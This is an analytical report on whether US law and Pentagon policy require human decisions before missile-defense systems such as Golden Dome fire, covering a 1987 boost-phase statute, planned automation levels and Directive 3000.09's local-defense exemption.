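Congress's ban covers command and control systems for strategic defense against ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase, the part of the flight where time pressure was worst. It does not cover midcourse or terminal defense, or defenses against drones and cruise missiles.

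Within that part, a system may not permit the defense to "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire except by affirmative human decision". The word "affirmative" seems to rule out a human on the loop, because an officer who fails to press a stop button hasn't made an affirmative decision. The rule also seems to cover a system that normally waits for approval but has a switch for fully automatic fire, because that system would still "permit" fire without a human decision.

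The decision must come from "an appropriate level of authority", which the section doesn't define. The section doesn't mention the president, so an officer on duty could qualify. This fits the time available better than requiring the president to decide, but it also lets the executive branch decide how junior that officer may be.

The word "initiate" is also ambiguous. It could require a decision for each missile, or a single decision to open fire, after which computers assign interceptors to everything that rises. Defense against a large attack would almost certainly have to rely on a single decision. The table shows how the wording applies to several designs.

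| Design | Likely result under section 224 |
|---|---|
| An officer approves each boost-phase shot | Allowed |
| An officer approves once after a launch, and computers assign the interceptors | Probably allowed |
| The president authorizes automatic boost-phase fire in advance, for a period of alert | Unclear |
| The system fires at rising missiles unless an officer stops it | Barred |
| The system fires automatically at warheads in midcourse | Not covered |
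| A base's guns fire automatically at drones | Not covered |

Advance authorization is the hardest case, and the text of the law doesn't settle it. The more natural reading is that someone must decide to fire at an actual threat. Otherwise, a single order on the day the system entered service would satisfy the law for years, which a Congress worried about computers starting a war is unlikely to have intended. Defenders of advance authorization could still argue that the president has made an affirmative human decision, only earlier.

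### Why nobody had to apply it

The boost-phase layer never reached orbit. In 1987 the White House was pushing to reinterpret the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited missile defenses, so that it could test SDI weapons. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, congressional Democrats and the Joint Chiefs of Staff united in response to defend the treaty's established meaning.

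The Joint Chiefs also insisted that SDI go through the Pentagon's normal review for new weapons, which begins with a statement of what the weapon can accomplish. The SDI office's plan consisted mainly of theoretical components. The review dragged on, and by 1988 the program had returned to laboratory research.

In 1990 the House reduced SDI spending to $3 billion, almost $2 billion less than the administration had requested, Time reported. The Senate passed legislation that made it nearly impossible to decide on deployment in space by 1993.

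Even the program's supporters expected it to take years. In the Heritage Foundation's *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget*, a speaker for the program schedules a production decision for 2000 and full service for Brilliant Pebbles by 2006, assuming Congress grants the president's whole budget request. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 removed much of the reason for the project. Brilliant Pebbles ended in 1994, according to Defense One (2025).

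Treaty limits, budgets and unfinished technology were enough to stop the boost-phase layer, regardless of whether a person or a computer would have given the order to fire. Congress therefore never had to choose between the human-decision rule and a weapon that was ready to deploy. Keeping the rule for such a weapon would have been expensive, since even 30 seconds of decision time can more than double the number of interceptors needed against a solid-propellant missile. The rule added no such expense when it passed in 1987, so its passage is weak evidence that Congress would have paid for the extra interceptors to keep it.

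### Is the law still in force?

Section 224 is probably still law. The 2010 notes give its full text and mention no repeal. An edition of the U.S. Code certified in August 2025 no longer reprints the sentence and only summarizes it in the past tense, as a provision that "prohibited" such funding. The editors use the same style for orders that agencies carried out long ago, which suggests that they think the section no longer has any effect.

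But the editors of the notes can't repeal an act of Congress, and when Congress repeals a provision, they record the date and the repealing act. They did this for section 226 of the same law, which barred deployment of a missile defense unless Congress specifically authorized it. Congress repealed that section on February 10, 1996. It repealed section 222, on contracts with foreign companies, in January 2011.

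Congress has since repealed more old defense provisions. The legal publisher Counsel Stack's copy of the U.S. Code's *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget* lists repeals from December 2024 and December 18, 2025, including the repeal of a 1984 provision on managing technical data, but it lists no repeal of section 224.

The sentence refers to strategic defense in general and has no end date. Congress could have set one, as it did elsewhere in the same 1987 law, which barred a certain kind of antisatellite test only until October 1, 1988. A government lawyer could still argue that the section stopped applying when SDI ended, because its heading names that program.

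The lawyer might also point to a later law, from December 2017, in which Congress directed the Missile Defense Agency to develop, if it received the money, a layer of interceptors in space "capable of providing boost-phase defense". The required plan included work on fire control and a possible live test in fiscal 2022. The provision didn't specify who would decide to fire. The agency can build such a layer and still require human approval to fire, so the two laws don't conflict, and courts are reluctant to find that a new law has repealed an old one by implication.

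If section 224 is in force, it already applies to the space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome. The Space Force has awarded $3.2 billion in prototype contracts, and Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports that the interceptors are to engage missiles in the boost phase as well as later. Under section 224, the government can pay for the interceptors but not for command and control that would let them fire on a missile in the boost phase without a human decision.

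According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has said that its control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates. Section 224 wouldn't prohibit that plan for midcourse defense. For the boost phase, it would prohibit a wartime setting that removed the human decision, even if operators left that setting off in peacetime.

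The section sets no penalty and requires no report to Congress, so members would have to find out for themselves what the software allows. An administration that wanted automatic boost-phase fire could ask Congress to repeal the section, or it could read "affirmative human decision" broadly and treat the president's advance order as enough.

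## What does Golden Dome plan to automate?

Golden Dome revives the plan for interceptors in orbit, but most of the automation its officials describe is in the software that would connect the weapons. This software would combine reports from many sensors and choose which weapon should engage which missile. At its most automated setting, it might also give the order to fire.

President Donald Trump signed the executive order behind the program on January 27, 2025. Its goal is to defend the country against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland" and to make sure US nuclear forces could still strike back, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*. The order covers ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles from Russia, China and smaller powers such as North Korea.

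According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that supports the program, the order would require cyberattacks and other ways to stop a missile before launch, interceptors in orbit, on land and at sea, satellites that track a missile throughout its flight, and communications to link them. The list doesn't cover who orders a shot. The order also leaves out drones, which the Atlantic Council thinks the program should cover.

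### Two stages

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, gave the first public outline of the plan on September 17, 2026, after the Pentagon had kept it secret for more than a year and a half. By 2028, a first stage would connect mostly existing defenses to counter "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off before they can respond. By 2035, a second stage would add directed-energy weapons, quantum technology, and newer sensors and communications. El Cronista calls the stages Epic 1 and Epic 2.

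Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the first stage could be the existing Ground-based Midcourse Defense with a few changes. These might include Patriot batteries, extra protection for Washington and the command in charge of US nuclear forces, and batteries of THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), which hits ballistic missiles late in their flight.

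A defense of that size needs little automatic fire against ICBMs. Midcourse defense allows eight minutes or more, which is enough time for an officer to decide about 16 objects at 30 seconds each. The current interceptors are enough for only 8 to 11 objects, so the defense would run out of interceptors before the officer ran out of time.

Even if North Korea launched all 50 of the ICBMs that US intelligence expects it to have by 2035, four officers could decide about them in eight minutes, leaving decoys aside. Russia has 330 ICBMs and 192 submarine-launched missiles, according to an estimate the Atlantic Council cites. If it launched all of them at once, the defense would need 33 officers to handle just one warhead per missile, and many of the missiles carry several. The pressure to automate midcourse defense therefore comes mainly from the order's larger goal, which the Pentagon has put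 off until 2035.

### Cost and funding

In March 2026 Guetlein put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. In May the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system able to do everything the order calls for would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. That averages about $60 billion a year, compared with $18.5 billion in Guetlein's estimate.

The two estimates probably describe different systems. Guetlein has said that outside estimates don't reflect what the Pentagon is building. But a CBO official said in August that the Pentagon had refused the office's requests for briefings, so nobody outside the Pentagon can check whether $185 billion would pay for all of the order's goals or only some.

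Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion for Golden Dome by April, El Cronista reports. Funding for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, is much less certain. The administration requested $400 million through the regular budget and $17.12 billion, almost 98 percent of the total, through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. Congress has not passed the separate bill that reconciliation requires.

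The House bill includes only the regular-budget part of the request, $398 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. On November 16 the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed moving $9.4 billion of the rest into the regular budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* calculates that this would still leave the program about $8.1 billion short of the request. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the committee's Republican majority argued that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the program's success.

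Neither bill is law. The government is running on stopgap funding that expires on December 11. Such funding doesn't continue money that came through reconciliation, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, and The Straits Times' *Trump’s US$1.5 trillion defence budget request set to be blocked by Democrats* (2026) lists Golden Dome among the projects at risk.

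In August Guetlein warned that work could stop in October, according to Breaking Defense's *If funding falters, ‘there’s no Golden Dome,’ Guetlein warns* (2026). At least some of the work continued in October, when the deputy commander of Joint Task Force-Gold, a unit of about 100 people that prepares the system for operations, told reporters that the unit's mission "continues to grow".

### Interceptors in orbit

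The Space Force has made 20 agreements with 12 companies for prototypes of space-based interceptors, worth up to $3.2 billion in total. It wants to demonstrate an interceptor working with the rest of Golden Dome in 2028. The interceptors are meant to hit ballistic missiles in the boost phase and in midcourse, and hypersonic vehicles while they glide.

The program is a prize competition with four tests, which the Space Force calls gates:

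| Gate | What companies have to show | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | A design, with components tested on the ground | All 12 companies passed |
| Two | A system that can go into space | Flight tests begin in 2027 |
| Three | The system works in space | Not yet reached |
| Four | It works as part of Golden Dome | Not yet reached |

The first gate included moving data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrating propulsion. The Arms Control Association reports that not every company had to show the same things. Passing the gate therefore doesn't mean that 12 complete designs are ready. Each team that passes the second gate earns $126 million, and the first to finish gets another $40 million.

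Guetlein told reporters that the government will decide on production only after the fourth gate, and only if the interceptors prove affordable and the companies can build them in large numbers. The fourth gate is the first to test an interceptor with the command-and-control system that would direct it. Until then, nobody can show how the interceptor would perform with or without human approval.

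The Pentagon described space-based interceptors as "feasible — but not simple" in slides from August 2025, according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025).

### Joining the weapons into one system

Aegis, THAAD and Patriot each have their own radars and interceptors. The services still have to coordinate them partly by hand, under extreme time pressure. Golden Dome is supposed to make them work as one system. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands Joint Task Force-Gold, describes the principle as "any sensor, best shooter". For example, a ship's radar could find a missile that a battery on land then shoots down.

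Guetlein told Defense Daily that AI would help combine sensor data, pick the best weapon for each threat, guide the engagement and assess the damage. He wants to use data from military and commercial sensors and, in some cases, allied and civil ones.

Combining the data means working out which reports describe the same object. Suppose a satellite, a ship and a ground radar each report an object over the Pacific. If all three have detected the same missile but the software counts it as three, the defense may waste interceptors. If the software merges two missiles that are close together, one may get through without anyone firing at it.

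Small timing errors make this harder. A warhead travels about 7 kilometers per second, so if two sensors' clocks differ by a tenth of a second, the positions they report for it will be about 700 meters apart. Major General Frank Lozano, then in charge of the Army's missile programs, told Defense News in March 2025 that he wanted to relieve soldiers of tasks such as checking that timing data matches satellite time. This kind of automation doesn't decide whether to fire, but an error in it could still lead to a wrong shot.

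Matching weapons to threats affects the firing decision more directly. Suppose two interceptors, in different places, have these chances of hitting two incoming missiles:

| | Missile A | Missile B |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Interceptor 2 | 80% | 30% |

The crew of interceptor 1 would naturally fire at missile A, the one it is more likely to hit. That leaves missile B to interceptor 2, and the chance of stopping both is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 percent. If interceptor 1 takes missile B and interceptor 2 takes missile A, the chance rises to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent.

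With ten interceptors and ten missiles, there are about 3.6 million ways to assign one interceptor to each missile. No crew could compare that many plans during an attack, so a computer has to do the matching. Computers have solved problems like this for decades, so the matching doesn't always need AI in the modern sense.

An operator asked to approve interceptor 1's shot sees a recommendation to take the worse of two shots, which makes sense only as part of the whole plan. If the operator refuses, the computer may have to change the other pairings. A person could instead check the overall plan, for example whether it protects the right cities and keeps enough interceptors in reserve, but would then no longer judge each target separately.

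After a shot, the system has to assess whether the interceptor hit the missile. If the software counts a miss as a hit, the missile may get through, while the opposite error wastes another interceptor. On the automatic setting, this assessment could itself lead to the next shot.

Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the software could spread to US forces overseas. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, a former Army missile defense commander, thinks it could support regional defense, according to MeriTalk's *Golden Dome Technologies Could Reshape US Missile Defense, Retired General Says*.

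### What have the tests covered?

In August 2026 officials disclosed two large tests. One took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to Defense Daily, Guetlein described the other as "a fall-based test" that hit its target but gave no details.

Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the program's deputy director, said the tests were meant to check software and new links between sensors and weapons. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the tests also covered the longest distances the program had attempted. Nine companies are guiding the development of the command-and-control network, and further tests depend on funding.

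The defense secretary said that a system at the June test "autonomously" targeted and eliminated threats, so software may have done more than recommend shots. But officials haven't published which setting the testers used, whether anyone approved the shots, or how often the system made mistakes.

| Task | What officials plan | What they have reported from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Combine sensor data | AI merges reports from many kinds of sensors | Testers checked software and links, with no published error rate |
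| Match weapons to threats | AI picks the best weapon | No separate result |
| Fire | Operators choose how much to automate | Hits on targets, with the human role unclear |
| Assess the result | AI judges whether the shot worked | No separate result |
| Intercept from orbit | A demonstration in 2028 | Ground tests only |

A successful hit doesn't show that the software can safely decide when to fire. On a test range, everyone knows that a target is coming and that it is hostile. To learn whether the system would hold fire when it should, testers would also have to present it with airliners, space launches and false signals, and count how often it tried to engage them.

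There is no public evidence that any part of Golden Dome now fires automatically over the United States. The program's first announced site, at Fort Story in Virginia, hosts tests of an Army surveillance sensor, and Guetlein declined to name the other Golden Dome systems there.

### "From none to fully automated"

On August 11 Guetlein gave the clearest official description of the human role. He said the goal is to let the people who run the defense choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". He expected them to use more automation as a fight became more dynamic, because events would move too fast for humans to keep up.

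On September 14 he added that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. He said that as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation."

He can't have meant "none" literally, because he also said AI is part of the system's foundation, and nobody could combine so much sensor data without software. At the lowest setting, a person would probably approve each shot after a computer had merged the tracks and recommended a weapon.

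The other end of the scale, "fully automated," most likely includes automatic engagement. Just before he described the setting, Guetlein listed the work that needs AI, and the list included carrying out the defensive action. He didn't say outright, though, that the system would fire without approval.

Aegis crews can already choose among such settings, but a captain's choice applies to one ship, while a national setting could affect weapons thousands of kilometers apart.

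How much this matters depends on whether there is one setting or many, which Guetlein didn't specify. Suppose missiles are rising from a distant launch site while other warheads are already in midcourse. The interceptors in orbit have seconds to act, and the ones in Alaska have minutes. With a single setting for the whole system, a commander who sped up the orbital interceptors would also remove human approval from the Alaskan ones, where there is time for it. Separate settings for each type of weapon would avoid this and let commanders keep a human decision in the boost phase, as the 1987 law seems to require.

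### The case for taking people out

Lisa Porter, a former deputy head of research and engineering at the Pentagon, argued in August 2025 that Golden Dome's command and control must be fully autonomous because hypersonic salvos and massed missile attacks leave little time to respond (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Her position goes further than making autonomy a selectable setting.

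An attendee at the Pentagon's 2025 industry day told Defense One that a defense built for a handful of missiles might now face hundreds from Russia or China. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, wants an automated network that responds in milliseconds instead of systems that depend on decisions made at human speed, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

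Milliseconds make more sense as a target for passing data between sensors and weapons, where many small delays can add up, than for the whole response. A whole response in milliseconds would exclude people, who need about a quarter of a second just to react to a light, but saving a quarter of a second rarely matters when an interceptor takes minutes to arrive.

Porter's argument is strongest for the boost phase, where an interceptor may not reach the missile if the decision to fire takes even 30 seconds, and for the task of matching hundreds of weapons to hundreds of threats. It is weaker for midcourse defense and for glide vehicles that satellites can follow, because people usually have minutes to decide. The matching could also be fully automated without automatic fire, with a computer drawing up and constantly revising the plan and a person authorizing it.

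The Army also wants to automate so that it needs fewer soldiers. A launcher now typically has a crew of two or three. For Golden Dome, Lozano described missiles in containers or in the ground that soldiers might check only every couple of weeks and test remotely. He also wanted AI to take over work in the control centers. The Army would build on the defense it is developing for the US Pacific island of Guam.

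Lozano's plan for the control centers starts with a list of everything operators do at each terminal. The Army would then identify the data behind each decision, write down how a person should weigh it, and program AI to reach the same decision. He said there would be "trigger points" where the software lacks the authority to decide and must return the decision to a person.

Dan Wald, an AI director at Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the companies developing interceptors, described a similar change. He would move people from in the loop to on the loop and cut the number needed for fire control from a dozen to "two men in a can". He also spoke of software that gives recommendations, so he may have meant that a person would still approve the shots.

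Cutting crews can create a need for automatic fire. Suppose a crew is cut from twelve people to two, and each person takes ten seconds to approve a target. If everyone could approve targets, twelve people could handle 72 a minute and two could handle 12. An attack with 40 targets a minute might seem to require automatic fire, even though the larger crew could have handled it. In practice, many of the twelve would have had other jobs, but the remaining two would still have less help when something looked wrong.

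Fewer crews would save money and let the Army protect more places, which matters for a defense that has to cover a continent. The Army could get most of those savings by automating launcher checks and maintenance while keeping enough people to make targeting decisions.

### Who changes the setting?

Gopalaswamy and Dant object that Guetlein has described a slider without saying who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system then carries out on its own, and which it has to refuse. They also ask what happens if an object looks like a launch but could be debris, or if an enemy learns what moves the slider.

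They agree with Porter that in a large attack, a person would not have time to decide on each shot by the interceptors in orbit, but they object that the rules for those shots have to exist beforehand. They argue that governments faced similar questions about nuclear command for 70 years and answered them with doctrine and law instead of software.

They use two drone incidents to show that finding a threat isn't enough. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but couldn't establish their purpose, and nobody there had the authority to act. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor.

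A more automatic setting might not have helped in either case. At Langley, the software would also have lacked information about intent. At Tower 22, an automatic defense might have saved the soldiers, but unless it could tell the two drones apart, it might also have shot down the friendly one or held fire to protect it.

The Pentagon may have answered some of these questions in secret. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors* reports that Guetlein has defended the program's secrecy as a way to keep information from adversaries. Publishing the exact number of missiles that triggers automatic fire would help an attacker. But the government could say who has the authority to change that threshold, and whether software can ever change it, without revealing the number.

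Gopalaswamy and Dant also found no purchase in the contract awards of the rules that connect sensors to weapons, a model to rehearse them, or a test to prove them. The nine-company consortium and the software tests show that the Pentagon is paying for the network itself. Spending still leans heavily toward weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposes $32 billion for defensive interceptors and another $170 million for air and missile defense software, although other parts of the budget may include more software.

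A fixed rule for setting the slider is a serious problem because it lets an enemy move the slider. Suppose the system switches to automatic fire when more than 20 objects appear within a minute. An attacker could send 21 cheap decoys to trigger automatic fire and waste interceptors, or 19 real missiles to keep the defense waiting for human approval. A commander who changes the setting by hand is harder to predict but needs time to understand the situation.

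If software can raise the setting by itself, "100% human-in-the-loop" applies only until the software's estimate of the threat rises. People would approve each shot in quiet periods, but a false alarm that looked like a large attack could remove the approval step when it was most useful.

The first stage is meant to stop a decapitation strike, which would be a surprise and so would probably come while the system was on its peacetime setting. An officer should still have time to approve shots against an ICBM, but may not against a missile from a submarine near the coast or drones launched close to Washington. The Pentagon could accept that risk or allow automatic fire around a few important sites all year. Guetlein hasn't said which he prefers.

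Such an attack would also target the people at the top of the chain of command. The defense can't depend on reaching them, so someone has to delegate engagement authority in advance, either to officers on duty or to the system.

Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest learning from Israel's Home Front Command, which protects civilians. When a radar detects an attack, the command's system can issue a warning within seconds without human involvement. People wrote the rules in advance, and thousands of real launches have tested them. The parallel is useful for preparing and rehearsing rules, but a false shot could kill people, whereas a false warning sends them to shelters for a while. Golden Dome will also have far fewer real attacks to learn from, so it would need stricter proof from simulations and tests before it could fire under prewritten rules without human involvement.

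Lozano's trigger points are the closest thing to an official answer on what the system must refuse. They would help only if someone was ready to take the decision back. With two people on duty and several decisions returning to them at once, time could run out on some before anyone looked at them. The designers have to choose in advance whether the system then holds fire or shoots.

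## What do current rules allow, and has the exception grown?

If Golden Dome's software can order fire without a person, Directive 3000.09 determines which officials must approve that design. The directive's local-defense exception exempts some automatic defenses from that approval. In 2012 the exception covered weapons like the guns on ships and around bases. The Pentagon widened it in 2023, and the current wording sets no distance at which a defense stops being local.

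### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public version of its policy, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that an operator can override still counts, so a Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under this definition.

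The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and a commander may exercise that judgment when switching the system on. This is why Horowitz could write that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop.

The services have to test every autonomous weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, review whether it is legal, and train its operators. The weapon also has to complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get input from the operator.

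Most autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and whether engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

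Four kinds of weapon don't need this review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, as long as they have no automatic mode.
2. Supervised automatic weapons for local defense of bases with people on them and of crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles.
3. Supervised automatic weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.
4. Automatic weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

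The second and third are the current local-defense exception. Exempt weapons still go through testing, legal review and the Pentagon's normal purchasing rules. Those rules must also require programs to record why a weapon is exempt, but the directive doesn't require programs to publish the reason.

The senior officials can approve a weapon outside the four groups, or the deputy secretary of defense can waive their review when there is an urgent military need. Any one of four officials can now request that waiver. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits this limit, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver doesn't cover that paragraph.

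### The exception in 2012 and 2023

The 2012 text stayed in force for ten years. A 2017 change updated only titles and references, and the exception has the same wording in the Department of Defense original and the 2017 copy.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "local defense" | "local defense" |
| Attacks | "time-critical or saturation attacks" | "time-critical or saturation attacks" |
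| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Targets | Anything except humans | "materiel targets" |
| Bases | "Static defense of manned installations" | "Static defense of installations with personnel", including "networked defense" from another place |
| Crewed platforms | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | "Onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel" |
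| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not covered | Covered when "operationally deployed" |

Changing "manned" to "with personnel" makes no practical difference. The new wording on targets also doesn't seem to narrow the exception much, because a crewed bomber is still materiel.

The word "networked" matters more. The 2012 text required a weapon defending a ship or base to be on that ship or at that base. Since 2023, a weapon on one ship can defend another using data from a third, and a weapon defending a base can be somewhere else. This can improve a defense, because sensors farther out give the crew more time to decide.

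Automatic engagement was acceptable partly because operators had physical access to the weapon. A ship's crew can cut the power to a gun on its own deck, but a base must rely on a communications link to stop a launcher 50 kilometers away.

Extending the exception to uncrewed vehicles and vessels removed another part of the original justification, because automatic fire then protects equipment rather than a crew with no time to react. The paragraph on uncrewed vehicles and vessels also omits the words "local defense" and "time-critical or saturation attacks". Read literally, it lets a supervised weapon fire automatically to protect a deployed drone even when an operator would have had time to approve the shot.

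The 2023 text also dropped a safeguard. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets by themselves if communications failed. But the 2023 text added a requirement that engagements stay within an intended area, where the 2012 version had mentioned only time.

Commentators paid little attention to these details. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, described the new version as the first major policy update since then. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added clarifications, a flowchart and a working group to advise programs, but no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, called the new version inadequate and said it did not radically change the policy.

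These judgments are fair for the directive as a whole, since the senior review has changed little. But air defense systems need that review only if they fall outside the exception, and the new wording widened the exception.

Neither version defines "local defense". The 2023 flowchart, meant to help officials determine whether a weapon needs review, omits the phrase. Its criterion is whether a supervised weapon defends "platforms or installations with onboard personnel against time-critical or saturation attacks". An official who relied on the chart alone could exempt a weapon that would require review under the full text.

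### A base gun, a city and an orbital interceptor

The table applies the 2023 wording to several designs. These are readings of the text, since the Pentagon hasn't published rulings on them.

| Design | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A supervised gun fires automatically at drones attacking a base | Exempt |
| The same gun protects a remote radar site with nobody there | Senior review |
| The same gun fires at every unidentified drone near the base | Probably senior review |
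| Supervised lasers defend a whole city automatically | Senior review |
| The same lasers defend military bases in and around the city | Arguably exempt |
| Jammers stop drones over the city automatically | Probably exempt as non-lethal |
| An orbital interceptor can fire at rising missiles automatically | Senior review |
| An orbital interceptor can fire only at missiles an officer has selected | Exempt as semi-autonomous |

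The exception fits the base gun best, because the gun defends people in a fixed place, a crew supervises it, and it shoots at objects. But the exception covers only attempted attacks that are time-critical or come in large numbers, so it doesn't cover a single drone that hovers outside the fence and takes pictures. If the gun's automatic mode also fired at drones like that, as soldiers with a laser did on the Mexican border, it would go beyond the exception.

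A city isn't an installation in the ordinary military sense, so a network meant to defend the city itself needs the senior review. But a large city may have bases, ports and headquarters in and around it, and the Pentagon could describe the same network as defending those sites.

Suppose 20 bases each have an automatic defense with a radius of 10 kilometers, covering about 314 square kilometers. If the circles don't overlap, together they cover almost 6,300 square kilometers, roughly eight times the land area of New York City. Each defense could be exempt from review, and then nobody would have reviewed the automatic defense of the region as a whole.

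The directive offers some protection against this. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, may not use a weapon outside the exempt purposes without the senior approval. A commander who received guns to defend a base therefore couldn't order them to cover the surrounding suburbs without that approval. The rule offers less protection when the guns still defend the base but the suburbs lie within their range.

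The exception for local defense doesn't cover the orbital interceptor. A lawyer could argue that it does, because a missile attack is time-critical, the missile may be heading for a base, and since 2023 the weapon no longer has to be near the base it defends. But if an interceptor over the Pacific can provide local defense for a base in Montana, the word "local" excludes nothing. In the boost phase, the missile's landing point also can't be predicted yet, so there is no way to know whether the interceptor is defending an installation.

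An interceptor that launches automatically might still meet the directive's definition of a supervised weapon, which requires that operators be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The interceptor might fly for 70 to 95 seconds before the hit, and an officer could call it off during that time if the design allows it. This would give the officer more time to decide than approving the launch would. Without the word "local", the exception could therefore cover much of an orbital defense.

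The senior officials could still approve the interceptor, but their approval might not be enough to make automatic engagement legal in the boost phase. The 1987 law on missile defense appears to require a human decision in that phase, and a waiver under a Pentagon directive can't override an act of Congress.

The review may also come late. Formal development begins at a set milestone for large programs, and for others it begins after engineers review the preliminary design. "Fielding" means operational use and excludes tests and experiments. Depending on how the Pentagon classifies the prize competition for space-based interceptors, companies could build and fly prototypes before the first senior review. By then, changing how the interceptor receives its orders would cost more.

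### Other ways past the review

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on whether the Pentagon intends it "to only engage" targets that an operator selected. Two turrets could have the same hardware and software, and one could be semi-autonomous because its instructions require the crew to approve each target. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

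The directive partly closes this gap. It classifies a weapon with both autonomous and non-autonomous modes as autonomous, so a national defense system that officers can set anywhere from manual to fully automated is not exempt from review just because they normally leave it on manual. The rule covers such a system only if the Pentagon acknowledges that the automatic mode is intended for use.

Operators may also select a group of targets, such as "a particular flight of enemy aircraft," the directive's example. An operator who approves ten tracked drones together has probably selected a specific target group, which makes the weapon that shoots them down semi-autonomous. Approving a zone where the system may fire at any drone of a certain type for ten minutes doesn't count, because the directive states that a general class of targets isn't a specific group. The Pentagon can therefore use group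 approval over an area of any size without a senior review, but zone approval needs one unless it falls within an exception.

Microwave weapons and jammers may have the widest exemption. Automatic weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment don't have to be supervised or limited to local or defensive use. The 2012 text gave electronic attack as an example, and its glossary defined that term to include directed energy, so a microwave weapon that disables a drone's circuits might qualify. But if the drone falls on a street, or the beam also reaches an ambulance helicopter, the effect may be lethal even though the weapon is classed as non-lethal.

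An exempt weapon can also receive new software without a senior review. If senior officials have approved a weapon, a substantial change to its algorithms requires a new review. That rule does not apply to an exempt weapon, because it has no earlier approval. The Navy could replace the three fixed tests in a Phalanx with a machine-learning model, and the gun would stay exempt as long as its use still qualified for the exemption.

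Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) explains that engineers can trace why a system with fixed rules fired, but a trained model learns its own rules from data and can be wrong with high confidence in conditions that the data didn't include. The normal testing rules, which require tests of the AI, would still apply to the new Phalanx, and those tests would then be the main safeguard.

### The revision ordered in 2026

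The exception could soon change again. President Trump ordered an update of the directive on June 5, 2026, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports a 90-day deadline, which would have fallen on September 3, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gives early September. No revised directive appears to be public.

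In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that updating the directive rapidly could endanger American troops and allies. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if the revision speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He also pointed to the directive's current limits on where systems may be used, which matter most for automatic defense over a large area.

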